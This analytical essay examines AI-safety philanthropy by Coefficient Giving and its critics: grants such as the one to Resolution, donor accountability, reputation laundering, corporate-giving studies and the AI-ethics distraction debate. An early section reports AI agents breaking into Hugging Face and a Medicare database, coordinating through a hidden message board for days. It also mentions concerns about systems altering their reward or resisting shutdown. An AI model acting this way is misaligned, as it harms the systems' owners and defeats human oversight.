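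Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* offers some historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which may have saved a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded research on the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment avoided the subject. The March of Dimes, a charity, backed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine despite scientists' doubts. Coefficient Giving thinks donors are well placed to fund such work because they do not have to justify their decisions to voters or shareholders.

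These cases show that a private funder can be right when most experts are wrong, but not how often that happens. Famous successes are easy to find, but few people remember the donors who backed equally odd ideas that failed. The March of Dimes is also a poor example of what one rich family can do, because it raised its money from millions of small donors.

The funder's record is mixed, as expected from its approach. In 2017 Open Philanthropy began making large grants to David Baker's laboratory, which wanted to use machine learning to design proteins, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also funded research on gene drives, which can spread a chosen gene through wild mosquitoes. That research has advanced the science but has not yet saved anyone from malaria. After COVID-19 it supported campaigns for pandemic preparedness, but legislators never authorised most of the proposed funding.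 Coefficient Giving also suspects that it overestimates risky projects more often than it underestimates them.

### Which warnings came true

AI safety may be the funders' best example of an unpopular idea that turned out to be right. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, replied that the movement had been "right for some time about AI". Its members were warning a decade ago that AI would not necessarily do what people wanted. Singer's evidence is that OpenAI's agents had since hacked Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare database, and that Anthropic's agents had also hacked systems.

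Karnofsky's 2016 warnings were more specific and so easier to check. He expected AI systems to pursue their goals in more effective and unexpected ways as they became more capable. The Hugging Face breach fits this well, because the agents coordinated through a hidden message board and kept attacking for several days. The break-ins are weaker evidence for some of his other worries, such as a system that alters its own reward signal or stops its makers from switching it off.

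Nothing in 2026 tested the claim that AI could cause human extinction. People discovered and investigated these break-ins, while the argument about extinction concerns systems too capable for anyone to correct. The psychologist Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from "AI doom" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and many people in the movement would accept the distinction. Singer denies being a "doomer", and Olvera writes that many members, even in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, but that the stakes were high enough to justify work on preventing one.

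How much the break-ins should increase someone's fear of a larger disaster depends on how surprising they would be if AI were going to stay under control. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief that humans will permanently lose control of AI, and thinks break-ins like these are 90% likely in that case. If they are 60% likely even when humans keep control, because new software always has security failures, the reader's belief should rise only to about 14%:

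(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

If the break-ins are only 10% likely when humans keep control, the same calculation gives 50%. So a sceptic and a believer can agree on every detail of the Hugging Face breach and still disagree about what it implies about the risk of extinction.

Being right about a risk also does not show which organisations will reduce it, or that a particular grant did so. Karnofsky foresaw a real danger from AI, and in 2016 he mentioned OpenAI, then a nonprofit, for its efforts to make AI less risky. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents carried out the break-ins that Singer cites.

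The funders can reply that things would have been worse without their grants. One way to test this is to ask what OpenAI would have missed without Redwood's investigation. But METR's researchers took part too, so Redwood's counterfactual impact is only what its chief scientist added to their work. Any benefit also came after the breach, through lessons that might prevent another.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

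In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Coefficient Giving calls the grant its largest ever for AI safety. It is nearly as much as the funder committed to AI safety for all of 2024.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution's leaders want to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the AI companies, which have more money and work faster. They plan to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work, where they think researchers have more ways to check a result than when they are only trying to raise a test score. They will also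 run small and medium-sized experiments but will not train large models. They hope either to make progress or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

The public-goods argument fits this grant fairly well. A reliable method of alignment would help every developer, and a company in a race has little reason to pay for slow theoretical work that its rivals could use. However, the conditions on the extra $52 million concern growth, so Resolution could meet them by hiring good people and needing more computers, without making any AI system safer. Better conditions would be hard to write, and Project Tailwind's organisers warn applicants that avoiding a catastrophe is "nearly impossible to measure".

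If bed nets save one life for every $5,000 spent, $160 million would save about 32,000 people. To do as much good for people now alive, the grant would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 4 in a million.

Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days. In 2016 Karnofsky was much more cautious. He wanted his team to take plenty of advice and think hard before making any large grant, because well-meant work on AI could easily do harm.

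Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. That is a good reason to hurry if the forecast is right, but hurrying doesn't reduce the danger that worried Karnofsky. In explaining hits-based giving, Coefficient Giving itself warns that people who move fast without seeking consensus can easily trust their own opinions too much.

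### Paying for policy work

Policy grants need a further defence because they can affect rules everyone has to obey. These grants are generally lawful, since US tax law lets charities publish research and argue about policy, though it limits their lobbying and bars them from backing candidates.

Karnofsky's original plan was fairly modest. He was interested in supporting institutions that could publicly analyse whether and when governments should regulate AI, even if they only argued against regulation for the foreseeable future. He also saw that people paid to study a danger have an incentive to draw attention to it, which could lead to the premature regulation he feared.

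Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, including the one to Resolution, but not all. Complete openness is possible, at least for a smaller funder, since the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Manifund as a platform where everything is public. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles donors and advocacy groups, complains that Coefficient Giving's announcement of its new name did not mention Open Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that Tuna formed at the end of 2024. Outsiders could reasonably ask for a clearer explanation of the legal structure, but the omission does not show that anyone hid money.

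Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz always intended the research behind their giving as "shared infrastructure" for other donors. Opponents can also read what the staff publish and pay for their own research, but this mostly helps opponents with money. An AI company can fund a policy institute to respond to one it disagrees with, while a group of parents worried about chatbots probably can't.

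The companies' wealth is also a reason to think that a donor who stays out of policy is not neutral. If only AI companies pay people to work on AI policy, legislators will hear mostly from AI companies. Karnofsky made a similar argument in 2016, when he was more worried about hasty regulation than about too little of it. He argued that governments might act whether or not he funded anyone, so careful analysis would probably improve their decisions.

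He was right to compare giving with the likely result of not giving, but the argument would justify giving by almost any rich person with political opinions. An oil billionaire could say just as truthfully that staying out would leave climate policy to environmentalists. The argument also leaves out other ways to counterbalance the companies, such as public money for independent research. At most it shows that somebody should pay for a counterweight, and these donors still need a separate reason to be the ones who do.

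### Who authorised the donors

Coefficient Giving considers it an advantage not to answer to voters, and this may well help it find good ideas that most people reject. It also means that people who object to a grant cannot vote out whoever made it. Senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to the specialists, and Coefficient Giving says a typical AI grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

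Singer's reply does not answer this objection. He cites polls showing that more than two-thirds of Americans are concerned about the pace of AI development, and that most people who know the movement's principles support them. These polls are a good answer to officials who treat the movement's worries as foreign to ordinary Americans, but people can share donors' worries without authorising them to act. Singer also describes a movement of tens of thousands of people who give to effective charities. That description fits Giving What We Can's members better than it fits AI safety, where one couple supplies so much of the money.

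Berger comes closer to an answer when he says that philanthropy is filling in until regulators are ready, because this makes the donors' role temporary. His argument would be more convincing if it included a test for when regulators are ready and a commitment about what the donors would then stop doing.

MacAskill and Mia Taylor suggest a different limit on donors' power in *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode from Forethought, the research organisation where they both work. They argue that wealthy people should consider letting others decide where much of their donated money goes. Moskovitz and Tuna already do this to some extent by relying on Coefficient Giving's staff, which may well lead to better grants than the couple would choose alone. But the couple still decide whom to trust with the money, and the public has no part in that decision.

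## The objection that large gifts buy a good name and unaccountable power

Americans were arguing about this kind of power a century before anyone funded AI safety. In the early 1900s, the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter a foundation to give away his fortune, and Congress never agreed. Some opponents thought his wealth was ill-gotten, and one called the proposed foundation "repugnant to the whole idea of democratic society", according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Plutocrats or Pluralists?* (2019). Those who thought the wealth ill-gotten could suspect him of buying a good name, but the complaint about democracy would apply even if he had earned his money fairly.

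### Private decisions about public money

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the general complaint in his book *Just Giving* (2018). According to Worth, a business magazine, he became interested in the subject through private fundraising for public schools in Palo Alto, a rich Californian town. He looked at the data and found that poorer neighbourhoods did not raise money this way.

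The tax system widens the gap. If a parent who pays tax at 35% gives $1,000 to a school and deducts it, the gift costs the parent $650 and the government $350. The parent has in effect directed $350 of public money to a school that was already well off. A billionaire who endows a foundation also directs public money, on a far larger scale.

Reich said in Carver's interview *State-Sponsored Empire Building* that big donations and large foundations are "the most problematic for a democracy". Shops lose money when they displease customers and politicians lose office when they displease voters, but a foundation with a large endowment can keep operating even if it displeases almost everyone. Reich is less critical of small donors, because many small gifts spread decisions about art, education and science among many people, which he thinks is good for a democracy. On this view, Giving What We Can's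 members are much less of a problem than Good Ventures.

He does not want to abolish foundations, though. According to *Just Giving*, Stanford PACS's summary of the book, he thinks they should aim at "discovery", meaning innovations that take a long time to produce results. He reasons that a foundation can run a slow experiment that companies and politicians would avoid, and the public can then decide whether to adopt what works. Coefficient Giving makes a similar case for hits-based giving.

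In *Book Forum on Reich's Just Giving* (Reich, 2018), Reich quotes the historian Stanley Katz's recollection that Reich once thought the relief of poverty was the only justifiable goal of charity, possibly under Peter Singer's influence. On that earlier view, these donors' bed nets would be easy to defend, but their AI grants would not. The argument from discovery comes close to reversing that.

The discovery argument suited AI safety well in 2016, when hardly anyone else would fund the field. It is weaker now that Coefficient Giving commits so much money there. The argument also assumes that the public can eventually see how the experiment turned out. This is possible for a new method of detecting deception in an AI system, which engineers can test and governments can then require or ignore. But voters cannot judge whether a grant lowered the chance of human extinction, even in hindsight.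 Grants for policy campaigns fit the argument worst, because a donor who campaigns for a rule is no longer leaving the public to decide what to adopt.

### Help that puts people in a weaker position

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, is more interested in how a gift changes the relationship between giver and recipient. She discussed her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) in the Prindle Institute's *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022). The presenter summarized her view that a purely ethical look at charity misses how it changes personal and political relationships. In a review of the book, the philosopher Boesch (2024) takes its lesson to be that good donors consider how their giving affects a society's democratic ideals.

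She argues that a gift can make people subordinate, or be paternalistic, even when it does them good. Suppose Hanna Berg, the invented shipping magnate, pays all the costs of a village's only clinic and renews the grant each year if she is satisfied. The clinic is excellent. The head nurse thinks Berg has chosen the wrong opening hours, but keeps quiet because nobody else would pay the staff. Berg has never threatened anyone and may not know that the nurse disagrees. The nurse still has to please her, whereas a nurse in a public hospital does not have to please any single taxpayer.

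Paternalism is a separate problem. If the villagers want a well and Berg gives them nets because she thinks they would choose badly, she replaces their judgement with her own. GiveWell's method is somewhat paternalistic too, because its staff recommend programmes over cash, which would let a poor household decide what it needs. The staff have a fair answer for nets. Malaria mostly kills young children, who could not buy a net with the household's cash, and nets also protect neighbours by killing mosquitoes. That answer would not cover every programme that outsiders prefer to cash.

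Other philosophers have made related complaints about effective altruism. Leif Wenar of Stanford published *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* in Wired in 2024, as a court was sentencing Sam Bankman-Fried. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called it one of two "mighty takedowns" of the movement from that time, though he also found the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's criticism of Wenar's article sensible. Crary (2024), another philosopher, cites Wenar in arguing that human lives are more complicated than effective altruists admit. She says aid experts knew before the movement existed that an intervention can do well in a randomised trial and still fail in ordinary life. She also objects that the movement's idea of "evidence" is a technical programme from welfare economics, which its supporters present as common sense.

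If Crary is right, donors who rely on trials have power over both the money and what counts as success. People in the villages where a trial is run may know what it missed, but they have no vote on the next grant. Her criticism applies much less to AI safety, where funders have no such trials.

### Whose catastrophe?

The best-known criticism from within the field of existential risk is *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021). They agreed that studying global catastrophes is vital, but argued that the existing methods were unfit and might even increase the danger. They said a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. As they explain in the paper's 2024 version, this approach defines an existential risk by the loss of enormous future value, where "value" rests on utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist assumptions. Transhumanists want people to use technology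 to go beyond present human limits.

These assumptions affect what counts as a disaster. Most people would probably be delighted if humanity lived comfortably on Earth for another million years, even if it never settled other planets or improved on the human body. Someone who compares that future with a galaxy full of happy minds might call it an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach does not represent the values of most human beings, and that it suits the interests of elites who themselves add to the risk. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) similarly described the movement as a conservative project that concentrates decisions among a few technocrats.

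The objection is weaker against AI safety than against longtermism, because Karnofsky's 2016 case for AI grants relied little on the far future. But the donors' values still affect less obvious choices, such as how to divide money between preventing extinction and preventing AI disasters that would kill a million people.

### How a gift works on other people

Putting a donor's name on a building or gallery is the simplest way to turn money into reputation. The usual example is the Sackler family, some of whose members owned Purdue Pharma, which launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading people about the drug's risk of addiction. But for many years museum visitors knew the Sackler name mainly from galleries, including a wing at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, which removed the name in 2021 after protests. Critics call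 this kind of giving reputation laundering, meaning the use of gifts to improve the standing of a person or firm whose wealth or conduct is open to criticism.

The wing opened in 1978, before OxyContin existed, so the family cannot have paid for it to distract anyone from the drug. The name on the wall was still useful when the family later needed it. "Laundering" can therefore describe the effect of a gift without proving the giver's purpose. That effect may not last, since protesters eventually targeted the museum because of the name.

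A gift can also keep people quiet. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a study of corporate giving, collects several examples. Save the Children, which had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states and cities, received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009 and dropped the campaign in 2010. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that the money was the reason. Peabody Coal stopped giving to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, after the branch criticised fossil fuels to a federal regulator. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends."

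Cremer thinks that fear of losing money also discourages criticism in existential risk research. She and Kemp sent their paper to more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and it went through 28 versions. Cremer wrote in a forum post that some people tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars privately told her and Kemp that criticising central figures in the movement could cost them grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," she added.

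The post is good evidence that some researchers were afraid, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy punished anyone. Its author had also just been through a painful dispute. Still, fear can discourage criticism even if a funder never punishes critics, and outsiders will rarely see the papers that people decided not to write. William MacAskill replied to the post in the movement's usual friendly manner, saying he was sorry and would be excited to fund in-depth criticism. Such funding would support critics financially but also make them dependent on the people they were criticizing.

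Gifts can bring useful contacts too. A leaked 1994 document from the oil company Mobil's foundation listed "Benefits to Mobil" for most of its grants. One benefit of paying for a groundwater study, for instance, was that Mobil might get to take part or see the findings early. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Nothing suggests that he gave in the hope of such an introduction, but he would have been less likely to get it without giving.

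Finally, recipients can argue for a donor's position while seeming independent. When AT&T wanted to buy its rival T-Mobile, a homeless shelter in Louisiana wrote to the federal regulator in support. AT&T's foundation had given the shelter money five months before the companies announced the deal. GLAAD, a gay rights organisation, also supported the merger, and its president and six board members resigned after the press reported that it had taken AT&T's money. A Monsanto executive wrote in an email about advocates for the company's weedkiller that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" so as not to harm their credibility.

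### What economists have measured

Anecdotes like these do not show how common the practice is. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) tried to find out in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, using the 1998 to 2014 tax returns of 324 foundations belonging to large American companies.

The economists looked at changes over time because a company may give more in a powerful politician's district for reasons unrelated to influence. Bank of America, for example, gives to charities in New York because many of its staff live there, and New York's representatives like to sit on the financial committee for much the same reason. For each company and each member of the House of Representatives, the economists counted how many of the company's main lobbying issues came under the member's committees. They then tested whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in the member's district when that number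 rose. Their strictest test removed the effects of steady ties between a company and a district, and of anything that made a district more attractive to every company at once.

Charitable giving rose when a politician became more useful to the companies, and so did donations from their political action committees (PACs), which give money to candidates. Both fell when a representative left Congress and recovered as the replacement gained seniority. In a separate comparison, a charity with a member of Congress on its board was more than four times as likely to get a corporate grant as one without, even after the economists allowed for size, location and type of work.

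Bertrand and colleagues used the PAC donations to estimate how much of the charity was political. They assumed that all PAC giving is political. A 1% rise in the number of relevant issues went with a 0.637% rise in PAC donations but only a 0.040% rise in charitable giving, so:

political share of charitable giving = 0.040 ÷ 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

Even this small share comes to $1.13 billion if it applies to all corporate giving in 2014, which was about $18 billion. That is about 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in a year. The estimate assumes that a committee seat raises the value of a dollar of charity and a dollar of PAC money by the same proportion. If the seat raises the value of PAC money twice as much, the political share doubles to 12.6%. The $1.13 billion figure also assumes that companies' direct gifts are as political as their foundations' grants, but companies do not have to disclose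 who receives their direct gifts. The study did not measure whether the companies got anything in return.

*Hall of Mirrors* addresses that question more directly. American agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments before finalizing them. The economists compared comments from companies and charities between 2003 and 2016 with records of corporate grants. If a company's foundation had given to a charity in the previous year, the charity was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. The language of their two comments was also more similar than that of other pairs, and the economists found no sign that the charity was using similar words to disagree.

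When a recent recipient had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was somewhat closer to the company's own comment. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company 33% more often. These results did not change when the economists controlled for the company's spending on lobbying the agency. However, they could not observe every phone call or meeting, and they measured the agency's explanation of the rule, which may differ from the rule itself.

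Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Charities may sell their support, or companies may look for charities that already agree with them and pay for them to speak up. The second is more innocent, but it can still mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the money and takes the charity's comment as independent.

### Why a rich couple may differ from a company

Both studies concern companies, which have products to sell and shareholders who expect a return, whereas Good Ventures is a foundation with nothing to sell. Moskovitz and Tuna may have investments that AI policy affects, but that would be a specific conflict of interest and would need its own evidence. The 6.3% figure does not measure how much of their giving is self-interested.

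The method in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* would also be bad at finding the influence that worries critics of effective altruist funding, because it detects giving that follows politicians from committee to committee. A donor who supports the same policy institute for ten years, whoever is in office, would hardly show up. Coefficient Giving's policy grants hardly require such detection anyway, because their stated purpose is to affect policy.

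The studies may understate the problem in one respect. The average corporate foundation in the 2020 study gave to 125 organisations a year, with an average grant of nearly $90,000. Most recipients could probably survive losing a grant that size. An AI safety organisation that gets most of its income from Coefficient Giving has much more reason to avoid offending it. But the charities most like those in AI policy are research and policy organisations, and *Hall of Mirrors* includes weak evidence that money has less effect on whether they comment, perhaps because they would have commented anyway.

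Any donor's paid allies can be mistaken for independent ones. Suppose a legislator is undecided about a rule and five institutes recommend it. If the legislator treats each recommendation as separate evidence that doubles the odds in the rule's favour, the odds rise from even to 32 to 1. But if one funder picked all five institutes because they already favoured the rule, they would have recommended it whether or not it was good, so their agreement is almost no evidence that it is. This holds even though every institute could be sincere. The legislator needs to know who funded the institutes and whether that funder also supports anyone who disagrees.

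### Testing the donors' motives

Nobody can observe a donor's motives directly, but a donor who mainly wanted a good reputation would probably behave differently from one who mainly wanted to do good. The table compares what a reputation-seeking donor might do with what Moskovitz, Tuna and their staff have done.

| A donor who mainly wanted a good name might | What these donors have done |
|---|---|
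| Choose causes that most people already admire | Funded AI safety when it seemed weird, but also bed nets and vaccines |
| Put the family name on the gifts | Used names such as Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving |
| Begin giving, or give more, when under attack | Set up Good Ventures years before Facebook's worst scandals, but promised $3.5 billion more for health two months after the White House memo |
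| Publicise successes and hide failures | Admitted that some programmes failed, but stopped publishing most notes of conversations and left some grants unpublished |
| Play down embarrassing associations | Left the phrase "effective altruism" out of the 2025 announcement of their new name |
| Abandon a cause that brings hostility | Roughly tripled their AI safety commitments in 2026 |

The best evidence of the couple's sincerity is that their giving has earned them little recognition from the people it helps, and some hostility from others. Berg gets her name on every clinic, but probably few of the people who sleep under nets funded by Good Ventures have heard of Moskovitz. In 2026 a presidential adviser, the Pentagon and some Democrats criticized the couple's AI giving. A donor who cared mainly about public approval could have given the AI money to children's hospitals instead, and almost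 nobody would have complained.

The timing of the health promise looks worse than it probably is. In July, before the memo, Coefficient Giving had promised $1 billion for 2026, and it gave reasons for spending faster that were unrelated to its critics. The care over the words "effective altruism" is harder to explain without some concern for image. But a sincere donor would care about image too, because a bad reputation makes it harder to hire people and attract other donors.

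Hostility is also weaker evidence than it appears, because people usually care more about some groups' opinions than others'. A donor might not mind the Pentagon's contempt but still enjoy the respect of AI researchers and philosophers. Among them, funding AI safety early may have been an excellent way to gain a reputation for foresight. Backing an unpopular cause also doesn't prove that someone is honest, since Bankman-Fried, who carefully cultivated an image as a frugal billionaire, backed AI safety too.

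On balance, Moskovitz and Tuna's behaviour fits a wish to do good much better than it fits reputation laundering. Most of what they have done would be a slow and inefficient way to improve a reputation. The charge is not absurd, though, because a Facebook fortune is open to criticism.

### Sincere donors can still have too much power

Reich and Saunders-Hastings could accept all of this and still object, because even with well-meaning donors, the public would have no say in the grants and researchers would depend on the donors' approval.

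Defenders can reply that if good motives do not make donors' power legitimate, critics cannot call it illegitimate because of vanity, and should stop asking what the donors secretly want. Defenders can also point out that a free society lets people spend money on causes the majority has not approved. Abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage needed rich supporters at times when most voters opposed them, and a rule that private money must never affect public policy would have silenced them too.

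The traditional defence of foundations goes further and treats them as a protection for democracy, because when many donors with different opinions support different causes, no government or majority controls every source of money for new ideas. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, presented the choice as one between plutocrats and pluralists in the title of its review of Reich's book.

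Pluralism is a good defence of philanthropy in general, but it requires many donors. American art museums have thousands of donors, so a curator who quarrels with one can look for another. In AI safety, a single couple has supplied much of the money. Their critics also have rich supporters, which gives the wider debate over AI policy some of the variety that pluralism needs. But that variety doesn't help a safety researcher who disagrees with Coefficient Giving and doesn't want to work for its opponents.

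Cremer proposed remedies in her post, including breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, paying for critical work and making funding decisions more open. Greater openness would have fairly minor drawbacks, and would help a legislator tell five independent opinions from one opinion repeated five times. Breaking up the funders could have larger drawbacks, because a committee that represented everyone might never have taken a chance on AI safety in 2016.

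Several funders could still take such chances while giving researchers somewhere else to go, as long as they made their decisions separately. The money that Coefficient Giving now directs for other donors makes the field less dependent on one fortune. But its staff also advise those donors, so a researcher who loses the staff's confidence may lose access to both sources of money.

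## The objection that the money built a field and drew attention from present harms

Some critics worry more about the work these donors leave out than about safety researchers' dependence on one couple. AI ethics is the study of harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, exploited workers, surveillance and the growing power of a few companies. Scholars in that field and writers on the left argue that donors paid for the institutes, courses, fellowships and prizes that made human extinction a respectable topic. They say this drew attention away from present harms, because the public, legislators and talented graduates can only attend to so much.

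The donors would agree that their money built a field. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that patient funding could do this, and he meant it as a reason to give. It is much harder to show that the money drew attention from present harms.

### How the money built a field

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade leading institutions that existential risk deserved their attention. The spending produced a group of people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

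Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the AI safety community formed and how it keeps going. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Their descriptive study covers web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers on safety, and prize competitions.

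They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who is curious about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, and finds forums where people debate the same ideas. Those debates lead the student to take a job building language models and to spend evenings reading safety papers that forum members have posted. One community has supplied the student's reading, friends and choice of career, though nobody has deceived the student.

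Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study, began it in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to give a small, close-knit group much more influence. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. The professors thought of the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere" and did not ask what the donor wanted to promote.

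Ahmed and colleagues' study is good evidence of how AI safety grew, but it can't show what happened to AI ethics or other neighbouring communities, which they chose not to examine in depth. Some of what they describe is normal, since most academic fields have their own career advice and prizes, but AI safety is unusual in how much of its work happens outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

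Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who also made the bait-and-switch charge, has tried to add up the money. Two summaries based on public data put it at $500 million and $883 million. Weiss-Blatt later wrote on X, in a post saved in *Test Information Space*, that both had left out $665 million at the Future of Life Institute and that the true totals were nearer $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Most of that $665 million came from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Adding all of it treats money that one institute received as money that the whole field spent. The totals are also out of date, because Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 alone.

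A large total also doesn't show that money determined what researchers thought. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which lists 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, finds that funding and research "stay out of step". If grants determined researchers' views, papers on a topic should increase soon after its funding does. This is only weak evidence against the critics, though, since a student who joins a training programme may take years to publish.

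### What the critics think was lost

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of language models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, had left Google after a dispute over it and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

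Gebru and three co-authors rejected the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that the harms of AI "are real and present" and result from what people and corporations do with it. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as ways to tell real media from synthetic, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imaginary risks.

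Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, thought the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, who included the Musk Foundation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. One such harm is to data annotators, who label the material that companies use to train AI. They do some of the hardest work in the industry for very little pay, and some of the material is psychologically disturbing.

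Gebru later made a broader argument with Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now opposes it. They coined the term TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies. As DAIR's *TESCREAL* explains, the letters stand for:

- **Transhumanism**, the wish to surpass human limits.
- **Extropianism**, an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism.
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that machine intelligence will cause a sudden break in history.
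- **Cosmism**, the hope that humans will spread through space and merge with their machines.
- **Rationalism**, here an online community, started largely by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason more accurately.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**.

They needed an acronym because the same people appeared under several headings, and spelling out those links for every person in the paper would have been unmanageable. The example given at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* was Bostrom, who helped found longtermism and whose institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

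In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task, come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among people pursuing AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead. A system that only diagnoses disease, for instance, is easier to test and control than one meant to answer any question.

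On this view, the safety movement distracted people from the AI companies, and the ideas behind it also helped to create those companies. Torres told Hendrix that hardly anyone would be discussing AGI today if these ideologies had never existed. That is plausible for 2010, when DeepMind's founders had few commercial reasons to attempt AGI, but much less so now that companies earn billions of dollars from general-purpose models.

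The technology writer Molly White makes the distraction argument more directly in a passage quoted in *Effective obfuscation*. She writes that once people believe AI might turn everyone into paperclips tomorrow, it is easy to distract them from algorithmic bias, artists' rights and "ghost labor", the hidden human work behind AI. She makes the same complaint about people who promise that AI will soon cure every disease.

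Left-wing essays from 2026 focus more on wealth. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic), Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (The Nation), Futrelle (2026) ridicules the Trump administration's attacks on the movement but considers its excesses "far worse" than gloom about AI. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring it billions of dollars more. Even if these writers are right about why rich people like the movement, it doesn't follow that work on bias or surveillance lost anything.

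### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about bias?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument by showing people warnings about extinction and then asking what worried them. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

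Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

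If warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, those who read the warnings should give these harms lower ratings than the control group did. The table shows the difference in each experiment, with a minus sign where the readers' ratings were lower.

| How participants rated AI's present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
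| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in June with a larger sample. The rise of 0.18 in February was clearly significant, but the later rises were not. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

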